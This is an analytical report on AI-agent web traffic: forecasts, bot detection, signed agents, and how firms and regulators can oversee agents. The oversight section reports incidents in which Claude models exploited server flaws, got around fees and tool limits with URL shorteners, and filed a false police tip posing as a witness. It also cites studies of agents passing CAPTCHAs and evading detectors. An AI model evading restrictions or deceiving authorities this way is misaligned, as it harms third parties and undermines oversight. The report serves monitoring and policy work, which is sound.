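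On the August call with investors, Prince predicted that non-human traffic could be as much as 1,000 times human traffic in five years "if the current trends continue". TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) attributes the prediction to Thomas Seifert, Cloudflare's finance chief, but Earnings Whispers lists Prince as the speaker.

Cloudflare's public data don't support Prince's number. Bots sent 0.55 requests for every human one in the third quarter. To reach 1,000 in five years, that ratio would have to grow about 4.5-fold every year, but it grew only 1.28-fold over the past year. At that rate it would reach about 1.9 in five years, and at the faster rate of 2026 it would reach about 5. The HTML ratio was already 1.35 in June, but it would still need to grow 3.7-fold a year, faster than spam grew at its fastest. Prince may have had a faster-growing part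 of the traffic in mind, such as agents alone. He also warned that he had "called it wrong at every point along the way", and his company stands to earn more if websites prepare for a surge in agents.

Public forecasting platforms don't appear to have a question on any of the four shares. A good question would use Radar's bot-class series with no content filter, cover a full calendar quarter, and set a date for reading the figure, because Cloudflare has revised several of its other series after publication.

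### Dates for the four counts

The same formula works for running agents. The central estimate is 200,000 unattended agents and about a billion people online, or one agent for every 5,000 people. The natural log of 5,000 is 8.5. If the number of agents grew 4.5-fold a year, as Google's tokens did, agents would outnumber people online in about 5.7 years, or mid-2032. If the number doubled each year, this would happen in 2039.

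A billion unattended agents running as they do today would use about 150 trillion tokens a minute, a thousand times the estimate for all providers in late 2026. They would also need enough work. Osmonbekov reports a PitchBook estimate that agents handle only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly hand to them. By that measure, the value of agents' work could grow 100-fold before the work ran out. A 5,000-fold rise in running agents would therefore require many of them to do things worth very little per hour, such as checking every few minutes whether a flat has come up for rent. That could happen if running an agent becomes almost free, but this requirement is a reason to put the central date later than 2032.

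The projection for payments starts from Black Friday, when agents placed one order in 6,150. If the ratio of agents' orders to people's grew 1.9-fold a year, as fast as Adobe's count of visits from AI services, agents would place half of all orders in 2040. At spam's rate of 3.2-fold, they would do so in 2034. Rudy Yang, the PitchBook analyst, told Osmonbekov that agents can't take full part in the online economy until companies solve payments and liability, and that favors the later date. Agents would reach half of all spending later still, because they mostly start with small purchases.

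The table's date for accounts is a judgment rather than a calculation, because no large platform has published even two figures for the share of its accounts that agents hold. The judgment rests mainly on the fact that agents can do most of their work through people's own accounts. A new service built for agents could quickly prove it wrong.

In the table, the "requests, all bots" row covers the question that closes in the fourth quarter of 2028, and the next row estimates the agents' part of those requests. Each range leaves about a 10% chance on either side, except where "never" has a higher chance than that. The ranges are judgments informed by the calculations, not statistical intervals.

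| Count | Central date | Range | Confidence | Chance by the end of 2028 | Observation that would move the date most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, all bots | Second half of 2028 | Late 2027 to 2033 | Moderate | 50% | Whether the all-request share stays near 40% and keeps rising in the first half of 2027 |
| Requests, agents alone | 2033 | 2029 to never | Low | 5% | Agent traffic in October 2027 compared with October 2026, in HUMAN Security's or DataDome's data |
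| Unattended agents running | 2034 | 2030 to never | Low | 3% | A large developer's count of agent sessions that no person watched |
| Accounts | After 2035 | 2029 to never | Very low | 3% | The first report from a platform with 100 million active accounts that separates agents from people |
| Payments, by number | 2037 | 2031 to never | Low | 1% | A figure from Visa or Mastercard for purchases that agents approved with no person present |

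## When detection has to change

Detection gets worse gradually as bots multiply, with no sudden change when they pass half of all requests, probably in the second half of 2028. When a site should change its methods depends on how much harm its detection mistakes do.

### How a fixed detector decays

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bot requests and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If *s* is the bots' share of all requests, Bayes' rule gives their share of the requests that the detector passes as human:

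bots among passed requests = 0.10 × *s* ÷ (0.10 × *s* + 0.99 × (1 − *s*))

When bots make 100 out of 1,000 requests, the detector passes 10 of those and 891 human requests, so bots make up about 1% of the traffic it passes as human. When bots make 575 out of 1,000, it passes about 58 of those and 421 human requests, so bots make up 12% of that traffic.

| Bots' share of all requests | Bots among requests passed as human | People among requests flagged as bots |
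|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 35.5% (all requests, third quarter of 2026) | 5% | 2% |
| 57.5% (web pages, June 2026) | 12% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 48% | 0.1% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row, but as bots multiply, its flags become more reliable and more of the visitors it passes as human are bots. Social-bot detectors had the opposite problem. Bots were rare, so their flags were less reliable. In the third row, 12% of the page views that a publisher sells to advertisers as human would come from bots, without the publisher knowing it. To bring that share back to 1%, the detector would have to catch 99.2% of bots.

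The detection rate may also fall as agents replace simpler bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trained four detectors to separate people from bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four each classified 30% to 39% of those sessions as human. If half of all bot requests came from agents, and 35% of those got through, the detector in the example would catch 77.5% of bot requests. At a bot share of 57.5%, bots would then make up 23.5% of the traffic it passed.

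### When to challenge a visitor

A site that doubts a visitor can issue a challenge, such as a puzzle or a code sent to a phone. Let *p* be the probability that the visitor is an unwanted bot, *H* the harm done by challenging a person, and *B* the harm done by admitting an unwanted bot. Challenging has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and admitting has an expected harm of *p* × *B*. The site should therefore challenge when

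*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

The costs in these two examples are invented but plausible. On a news page, a challenge costs the publisher 2 cents on average, because some readers leave before they see an advertisement, and an unwanted bot costs 0.2 cents in server time. The threshold is 2 ÷ 2.2, or 91%. At a bank login, a challenge costs a customer 5 cents' worth of time. If one password-guessing attempt in 1,000 succeeds and leads to a $1,000 loss, each attempt costs $1 on average, and the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or 4.8%.

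A 50% threshold is right only when the two harms are equal. If both sites also run the detector above, the bank should challenge even the visitors the detector passes once unwanted bots make 33% of login attempts. The news page should wait until they make 99% of requests.

Some measured shares fall near these thresholds. Account takeover attempts made up 3.37% of login traffic for HUMAN Security's median customer in 2025, and more than 13% of login traffic from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to PPC Land. A bank without a detector should challenge everyone at the higher rate but not the lower one. In the same region, 87% of traffic to heavily targeted businesses was attempted scraping, just under the news page's threshold. But if each scraped article also costs the publisher 0.8 cents in lost readers, the threshold drops to 67%, and the page should challenge everyone.

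A challenge is also worth less if bots can pass it. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) ran six agents against test sites protected by common defenses, including two kinds of CAPTCHA. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defense with at least one of the models tested. A challenge that stops no bots isn't worth issuing at any share. If a challenge stops only half of the unwanted bots, the site should halve *B*, which raises the bank's threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%.

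### From "bot or human?" to "whose agent?"

The threshold applies to unwanted bots, and many bots are welcome. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that the rates of benign and malicious automation differed by only half a percentage point across the interactions it analyzed. If about half of that traffic was automated, a visitor known to be a bot had roughly an even chance of being malicious. That is above the bank's threshold of 4.8% but below the news page's 91%, so knowing that a visitor is a bot wouldn't be enough reason for the news page to turn it away.

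HUMAN Security goes further and calls the margin between helpful and harmful automation "razor-thin". The half-point gap doesn't support that, because two kinds of traffic can be almost equally common and still be easy to tell apart. The even split may also be specific to HUMAN's customers and definitions, since Thales classed 40% of its 2025 traffic as bad bots and 13% as harmless ones.

The better argument for changing detection is that the same actions can be legitimate or criminal. A customer's shopping agent and a thief's card-testing agent may both move quickly through product pages and fill in a checkout form, but only the customer's agent has the cardholder's consent. HUMAN Security, which sells a product for managing agents, recommends judging whole sessions, because a password change looks harmless unless dozens of failed logins came before it.

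A shop visited by Ana's agent therefore needs to know which company runs it, who it is acting for and what she has allowed it to do. Bandara and colleagues propose that agents state this in each request. One line would name the agent, another would name the user or be set to "anonymous", and a third would carry a token linked to the user's account. An agent could then read a newspaper that its user already subscribes to.

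Knowing only which company sent a visit helps a site decide whether to allow it. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic sent about 96% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN observed in 2025, so a site could set its policy for most of that traffic with three decisions. But one company can run both a training crawler and a shopping agent, and a shop may well want to allow only the agent.

### Recognizing agents by their traits

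Many agents don't say what they are, so researchers have tested whether websites can recognize them anyway. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) had agents and students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site that recorded their browser settings and how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used similar evidence plus details of the network connection, and included three traditional crawlers. Fayolle and colleagues used only the network connection and the browser's traits, which a site can collect from a single visit.

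| Study | Agents tested | Human comparison | Best result | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 56 students | F1 of 1.00 | 0.63 to 0.80 from behavior alone, on a task left out of training |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 | 30 people | 100% accuracy on full sessions | F1 just over 0.60 after three requests |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | The authors, on two computers | 99.3% accuracy | 59.6% accuracy from network addresses alone |
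| Choudhary and colleagues | 1 | Over 14,000 recorded puzzle-solving sessions | Every agent session found | 30% to 39% passed as human by three detectors with no "agent" category |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a group's members a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns something to that group.

The results all show that current agents leave recognizable traces. Agents that run in the cloud are generally the easiest to spot, partly because of where their traffic comes from. Muse's requests, for example, come from data centers. Fayolle and colleagues also found that the "stealth" settings some agents offer often made them easier to detect. Choudhary and colleagues attribute their result to the software that operates the browser, not to how an AI model reasons, so their detector might miss an agent that uses different software. Another limitation is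 that their comparison bots were simulated.

A detector with near-perfect scores in the laboratory may still do poorly on a live site. Wang and colleagues kept roughly 109 of their 546 human sessions, about a fifth, for testing. Even if a detector wrongly flagged none of them, its true rate of flagging people could be as high as about 2.7%, using the usual 95% limit. Even a small error rate matters because agents are still rare. If one visit in 700 comes from an agent and the rest from people, a detector that finds every agent and wrongly flags 1% of people will flag about seven people for each agent.

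The human comparisons are also narrow. Kang's participants used the researchers' laptop, and Wang's were all undergraduates, though they used their own computers. None of the three studies with several agents tested whether its classifier could recognize a new agent or a later version of a familiar one. ChatGPT Agent's browser traits changed while Wang and colleagues were still collecting data.

Recognition takes time as well. In Wang's study, accuracy stopped improving after about a minute when the classifier used both browser traits and behavior, and after about three minutes with behavior alone. A site could use that evidence to protect a checkout, but an agent that reads one article may leave before the site has collected enough.

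Common defenses do worse than these classifiers. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, the controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid product.

Websites may even be able to tell which AI model is operating an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) recorded 14 models as they did tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and identified individual models with F1 scores of up to 0.96. Accuracy fell to near chance when the software connecting the model to the browser changed, though training on both kinds of software restored most of it. It was also hard to tell when a model was missing from the training data. The paper describes recognition as a danger to users, because a hostile site that knows the model can choose attacks known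 to work on it.

### How signed agents work

An agent that wants sites to recognize it can sign its requests. The main method is Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. If Ana's shopping agent used it, the process would go like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
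2. When the agent requests a page from a shoe shop, it adds a signature made with the private key, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key. The signature covers the shop's domain and has an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead.
3. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that sits in front of it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later requests.
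4. The shop checks the signature against the key. A match shows that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address.
5. The shop decides whether to admit, limit, charge or refuse the agent.

A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a name in a user-agent string, but it doesn't show that the operator is honest or that the request is authorized. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. Meunier and Major write that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognize them. The signer may not be an AI agent, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

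The working group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), excludes several harder problems: identifying the agent's user, describing a bot's intent, tracking reputations and telling unsigned bots from people. Chowdhury notes that Web Bot Auth also cannot express delegation. The shoe shop would learn which company runs Ana's agent, but not that Ana sent it or that she set a $100 limit. A payment standard such as AP2 can supply her approval at checkout, but not for the pages the agent reads before that.

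### Adoption and objections

Signing is still uncommon. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents and name four that don't sign: ChatGPT Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent does. Arkose Labs found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity, which suggests that signing is also uncommon among agents more widely. The standard is late. The working group planned to submit a specification for approval in April 2026, but it adopted the current draft only on September 1, and the draft's status page doesn't yet show a submission.

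Unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 75% after Gmail began to require sender authentication. If large sites start turning unsigned agents away, agents' operators will have a similar reason to sign, which could speed up adoption. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) argues that relying on agents to identify themselves voluntarily is a liability until they can prove what they are.

That pressure also worries critics. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns of a two-tier web in which trusted agents get in and anonymous ones face restrictions. A student who writes an agent to compare library catalogs could end up in the lower tier. Meunier and Major answer that small developers can sign their agents too, because signing needs no prior arrangement with each site and is far cheaper than buying a dedicated block of network addresses. Signing makes the student's agent identifiable,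 but a site that doesn't know the student may still refuse it.

The objection about gatekeeping is stronger. Most site owners won't judge thousands of operators themselves, so they will probably rely on a list from their security provider. Cloudflare serves 22.7% of websites, according to a count that Fayolle and colleagues cite. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that operators who want the company to recognize their agents apply through a form in its dashboard. Cloudflare also sets default blocking rules and is developing ways to charge for access. An employee of Cloudflare and an employee of Google, which runs its own agents, wrote the draft.

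The protocol has no central registry, and any site can check a signature for itself. Under its charter, the working group is also supposed to avoid bottlenecks and address the effects on the web's openness. These safeguards keep the standard open, but they don't limit how much influence a large provider gains from its list. Sites could reduce that influence by using several lists, or by giving unknown agents slower access instead of none.

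Signing is better for privacy than recognizing agents by their traits. A signature identifies the agent's operator and doesn't have to reveal anything about the user. To recognize agents by their traits, a site has to monitor every visitor, including people. Wang and colleagues, for example, derived 468 features from each visit. The privacy risk grows if agents also carry tokens linked to their users' accounts, because sites could then connect what an agent reads to a particular person.

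### Proofs of personhood

A site can also ask users to prove they are people. In a typical scheme, an issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't applied before, perhaps by examining documents or scanning their eyes. It then gives them a digital credential. In a well-designed scheme, the person's phone can show a site that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is, and each site sees a different pseudonym.

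Such a credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the person is at the keyboard. Ana could let her agent use hers, just as agents already use people's passwords. Proofs of personhood are therefore a poor way to measure unattended traffic, but they work well for limiting how many accounts one person can open. If Moltbook had required a different person's credential for each agent, the roughly 17,000 owners could have registered only about 17,000 agents instead of 1.5 million.

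Adoption is low. World, a project that scans people's irises, said in 2025 that it had verified more than ten million people, well under 1% of internet users. Fayolle and colleagues expect sites to make more use of weaker evidence, hardware-backed tokens such as Private Access Tokens. These verify a device rather than a person, so an agent running on Ana's own laptop might qualify.

The privacy objection is that an issuer may hold sensitive data, and people can't replace a leaked iris scan as they would a password. Cryptography can stop sites from learning who someone is, but people still have to trust the issuer at enrollment. Several issuers would weaken any one company's control and give people without a passport or a recent phone another way to qualify. But one person could then collect several credentials more easily, unless the issuers compared records, which would bring back some of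 the privacy risk.

The threshold depends heavily on what share of genuine users a requirement excludes. Suppose a bank requires a credential to open an account, 5% of genuine applicants can't or won't get one, and each lost customer costs the bank $100. The requirement then costs the bank an average of $5 per genuine applicant. If a fake account costs the bank $50, the requirement is worthwhile once more than 9% of applications are fake (5 ÷ 55). If the requirement excludes 20% of genuine applicants, the threshold rises to 29%. Both thresholds count only the bank's losses, so they are too low if the people it turns away have trouble opening an account anywhere else.

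## When human oversight has to change

Websites can refuse an agent they don't trust, but whoever runs the agent is limited by how many actions people can check in an hour. A firm can exceed that limit with a hundred agents, long before agents outnumber people online.

### What ten reviewers can check

The share of actions that people can check, up to a maximum of 100%, is

share checked = (reviewers × checks per hour) ÷ (agents × actions per hour)

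Suppose a firm has 10 reviewers who each spend two minutes on a check, for a total of 300 checks an hour. As in the earlier estimate of running agents, each agent takes a step every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. In most steps the agent only reads something, but three an hour affect someone outside the firm, for example by sending an email or placing an order.

| Agents | Outside actions per hour | Outside actions checked | All steps checked |
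|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 1% | 0.017% |

Ten reviewers have just enough time to approve every outside action by 100 agents before it happens, but not to read every step. Each reviewer can make 30 checks in the time an agent takes three outside actions, so the limit is 10 agents per reviewer. The limit is lower if the agents also run at night, because ten people working eight-hour shifts can cover only a third of what 100 agents do around the clock.

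With 1,000 agents, the firm has to sample. A random sample is good at finding errors that recur and bad at finding rare ones. If reviewers check a share *q* of actions and an error happens *k* times, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

At 10% checked, an error must happen 29 times before the chance reaches 95%. At 1%, it must happen 299 times.

If a firm adds agents while its reviewers still check 300 actions an hour, a recurring error takes just as long to discover but causes more harmful actions in the meantime. If one outside action in 3,000 is harmful, the reviewers find a harmful one every ten hours on average, whether the firm has 1,000 agents or 10,000. In those ten hours, 1,000 agents take about 10 harmful actions, and 10,000 agents take about 100.

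At that size, sampling alone is hard to defend, and an automated monitor has to check every action. Of the 30,000 outside actions an hour, 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 309 alerts an hour, roughly what the ten reviewers can handle. It would miss one harmful action an hour, while a 1% sample would miss nearly all ten. False alarms limit how far this scales, because with 100,000 agents the reviewers would fall behind if the monitor wrongly flagged more than about 0.07% of harmless actions.

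It also matters whether the monitor acts before or after it alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that acts first. When a classifier detects a model probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The trading pauses introduced after the 2010 flash crash also stopped activity first and left people to work out the cause. But each false alarm ends a legitimate task, about 300 an hour in the example. A firm might block only the actions it can't undo and let others proceed while the alert waits for a person to review it.

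### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior by Claude models on real websites and servers. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around tokens or fees that protected data, and used URL-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company didn't say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an incident rate from the report.

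In the best-documented case, on the night of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a police web page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), which carries an ABC News report, Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

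The police site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found the incident 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The department called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. The spam filter prevented harm, but it also kept detectives from following up a lead that made no sense, which was the most likely way for anyone to notice the incident sooner.

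According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction was blocking the model. A monitor that checked only for attempts to get around restrictions could easily have missed it.

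A rule based on the number of agents wouldn't have helped either, because the incident involved one model submitting one form. A reviewer who sampled 1% of actions would have had a 99% chance of missing it.

### Time to discovery

Harm from a recurring fault depends on how long it runs:

harmful actions before discovery = harmful actions per day × days to discovery

Halving the time to discovery prevents as much harm as halving the number of agents, and the firm keeps all of their work. Time to discovery is also easier to define than a headcount, which depends on whether helpers and idle agents count. Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 give it for several incidents:

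| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Days to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 |
| Earliest of three break-ins disclosed on July 30 | April | July 24 | 85 to 114 |
| Fourth break-in | January | August or later | At least 182 |

The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the models were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left them connected. These cases were more serious than the police tip, and Anthropic took longer to find them. Its reviewers hadn't been looking because everyone believed the models were offline, so having more reviewers wouldn't have fixed the problem.

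Time to discovery is a flawed measure because it leaves out incidents that nobody finds. A firm can keep a perfect record by never looking, and searching old logs makes its average worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. The company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that turned out to have had internet access. The company came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the January break-in there. Penalizing the company for the 182-day delay would discourage the kind of search that found the incident.

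Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. At two minutes each, one person would have needed about 150 years of full-time work to review those. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as severe. Finding the four again is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how much such a search misses. Even if they were a fair test, a method that catches only half of all break-ins would find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing transcripts of other Claude models, and might share their blind spots.

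Planting fake incidents would give a fairer measure. A firm could insert harmless ones into its agents' logs at random times, without telling the reviewers, and record how long each takes to find. Fakes that the reviewers missed would count against the firm, so it couldn't improve its score by not looking. The fakes would have to resemble incidents the firm hasn't thought of yet, which is difficult. An outside auditor would probably design better ones than the firm's own staff.

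### Whether numbers matter

One view is that the number of agents matters because institutions are sized for the volume of requests that people make. Imagine a complaints office that can handle 1,000 cases a week and receives 900. If agents make complaining so easy that filings double, the backlog grows by 800 cases a week. After a year it reaches 41,600, and a new complaint waits about ten months. This could happen even if every complaint were honest and every agent well behaved, so a rule against harmful agents would not prevent it. Courts, planning departments and police tip lines are vulnerable in the same way, because they also rely on the effort of writing to them to keep the volume down.

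The opposing view is that oversight should depend on what agents can do and how severe the harm could be. A million agents that check flight prices need less supervision than one that can break into a company's servers. The best evidence for this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The institute ran the model without the cyber safeguards that released models carry, so the 21% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but the exercise shows that a few dozen runs of a capable model can cause real trouble.

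People who hold this view add that a few operators produce most agent traffic, so governments can oversee agents through those companies, however many agents there are. The available data mostly support the premise:

| Source | Traffic covered | Largest operators |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security, in PPC Land | AI-driven traffic, 2025 | OpenAI about 69%, Meta 16%, Anthropic 11% |
| DataDome, in Pogorelec | "AI agent" traffic, mostly crawling, third quarter of 2026 | Meta at least 49.7% |
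| DataDome, in Pogorelec | Agentic browsers, September 2026 | OpenAI first, then Meta with 33% |

The two sources disagree about which company is largest, partly because they cover different periods and customers, but both find that a few companies send most of the traffic. Pogorelec reports that ChatGPT's cloud browser sent more traffic in September than Meta's Muse. Muse sent a third of agentic-browser requests, so the two companies together sent at least two thirds.

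Those shares cover only agents that DataDome recognized. If it recognized half of all agent requests, as assumed in the middle estimate of agents' share of traffic, and other operators sent the rest, OpenAI and Meta's combined share would be one third. Known operators also don't always declare their traffic. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising a crawler as an ordinary browser, and PPC Land cites 20 to 25 million daily requests from Perplexity's declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from an undeclared one. By those figures, 11% to 23% of Perplexity's crawler requests were undeclared.

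Governments could also oversee agents through the companies that host them. An analysis by Decodo, which sells tools for collecting web data, traced 53.5% of the world's bot requests to the United States, according to PPC Land. Virginia accounts for 27% of the US total, or about a seventh of the world's. These figures show where the data centers are but don't identify who rents them. Hosting companies know who their customers are and can cut them off.

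Concentration makes oversight possible but doesn't make it fast. Anthropic is one of the three companies at the top of HUMAN's list, and it still took 72 days to find a false tip from its own model. Concentration also does little to help the complaints office. If one company's agents file complaints for a million users, each user still has a right to complain, and the company has no good basis for choosing which complaints to hold back. It is therefore better to decide which agents need close supervision by how severe the harm from them could be, and to use their numbers to decide when public offices need more staff or new filing rules.

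### Rules that count users or require disclosure

Few existing laws depend on how many users a service has, and those that do were designed for human users. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can receive "very large" status. Every year, it must then assess the systemic risks it creates and pay for an independent audit. The Act's preamble allows companies to leave bots and scrapers out of the user count if they can do so without extra tracking of people, but doesn't require them to.

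That choice could decide which rules apply. If a platform counts 50 million users and 12% of them are bots, it has 44 million human users and could argue that it falls below the threshold. A rival with the same numbers would stay above it if it didn't subtract bots. Agents that use people's accounts make counting harder. If Tom's agent checks a marketplace every night and Tom never visits, the marketplace could reasonably count him as an active user or leave him out.

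Disclosure laws mostly concern conversations. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act also requires AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry machine-readable marks, with some extra time for systems already on the market. Neither duty requires an agent that only reads web pages to identify itself to the website.

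US states have narrower rules. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot avoids liability. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Maine requires notice when a chatbot used in trade could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human.

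None of these three state laws would cover the Philadelphia tip, even if it had happened in one of those states. The model wrote as if it were a witness, which is a serious deception, but it wasn't selling anything or seeking votes, and a police department reading a web form isn't a consumer asking a chatbot a question. To cover such cases, a law would have to apply to whatever an agent submits to a person or public body, not only to what it says in conversation.

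Official security advice addresses the problem more directly. On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the partners' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance lists reduced accountability among the risks and advises organizations to start with lower-risk tasks and expand in stages. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the guidance's advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains.

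This advice fits the review calculation well. A firm can check actions it can undo late or only in a sample, so its reviewers can spend their 300 checks an hour on payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. But the guidance is voluntary, and following it reduces the savings that led the firm to use agents.

### Identifiers, registers and incident reports

When an agent causes trouble, the person affected needs to know whom to contact. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, like an aircraft's registration. The identifier would link to information about the system and the people responsible for it. Signed agents already reveal their operator, but an identifier for each run would also let the operator find the right transcript among millions.

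The police could have traced the tip to Anthropic in July if the Philadelphia form had included such an identifier and someone had checked the spam folder. Outsiders sometimes raise the alarm. Rijo reports that the operator of da.gd, one of the URL-shortening services involved in the October report, contacted Anthropic.

The main objection is privacy. A permanent identifier would let websites link everything a person's agent reads. A new identifier for each task would avoid most of that, if only the operator could connect it to a user and did so only under a court order or similar legal process. Criminals wouldn't attach identifiers at all, so the scheme would mainly help with careless operators and with accidents like the October cases.

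Registering every agent would probably work badly, because the list would fill up with inactive agents, as Moltbook's did. Registering operators would produce a shorter and more useful list. The United States does something similar for recreational drones. An owner registers once and marks every drone with the same number, but is exempt if every drone weighs 250 grams or less. An equivalent rule for agents could exempt operators whose agents only read pages, such as a student with a library-search agent, and cover those whose agents spend money, file forms with public bodies or run code on other people's systems.

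Existing deadlines for reporting incidents start when a company discovers the incident, so they don't limit how long it can go unnoticed. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. The AI Act also gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident with a high-risk system, starting when they become aware of it. A false police tip that harmed nobody is too minor to meet California's definition. Even if it had qualified, Anthropic's nine days from discovery to notification would have met a 15-day deadline, and the 72 days before discovery would not have broken any rule.

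A reporting deadline therefore has to come with a duty to check what agents have done. A regulator could require operators to log every action that affects outsiders and have a monitor or a person review it within a week. Companies would object to the cost, but at the example firm the log would cover only one step in 60. Voluntary commitments are a weaker alternative. 102.5 The Bone reported that AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump in September 2026 to police themselves, and that he called it "morally binding".

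### Measurable triggers

The threshold in the first row below follows from the review formula. The other thresholds are judgments that a firm or regulator should adjust to the harm at stake. The last three rows concern public bodies and regulators, and the others concern operators.

| Trigger | Response it would justify |
|---|---|
| Outside actions exceed the number reviewers can check | Keep human approval for actions that can't be undone, and sample the rest |
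| Reviewers check less than 10% of outside actions | Run an automated monitor on every action, with people handling its alerts |
| Alerts wait more than an hour for a person | Add no more agents until the monitor raises fewer false alarms or the firm hires reviewers |
| Half of planted incidents remain unfound after seven days | Cut live internet access for the affected kind of task until the result improves |
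| One confirmed break-in to an outside system, however few agents are running | Stop all similar runs, tell the victim within three days and search past logs for other cases |
| A public office's backlog grows for eight weeks in a row, and agents file a fifth or more of new cases | Require each filing to name the person it is for, limit repeat filings and add staff |
| A platform has over 45 million EU users with bots included and fewer without them | Require it to publish both counts and explain how it identifies bots |
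| The three largest operators send less than half of recognized agent traffic | Rely less on agreements with individual companies, and require identifiers and operator registration |
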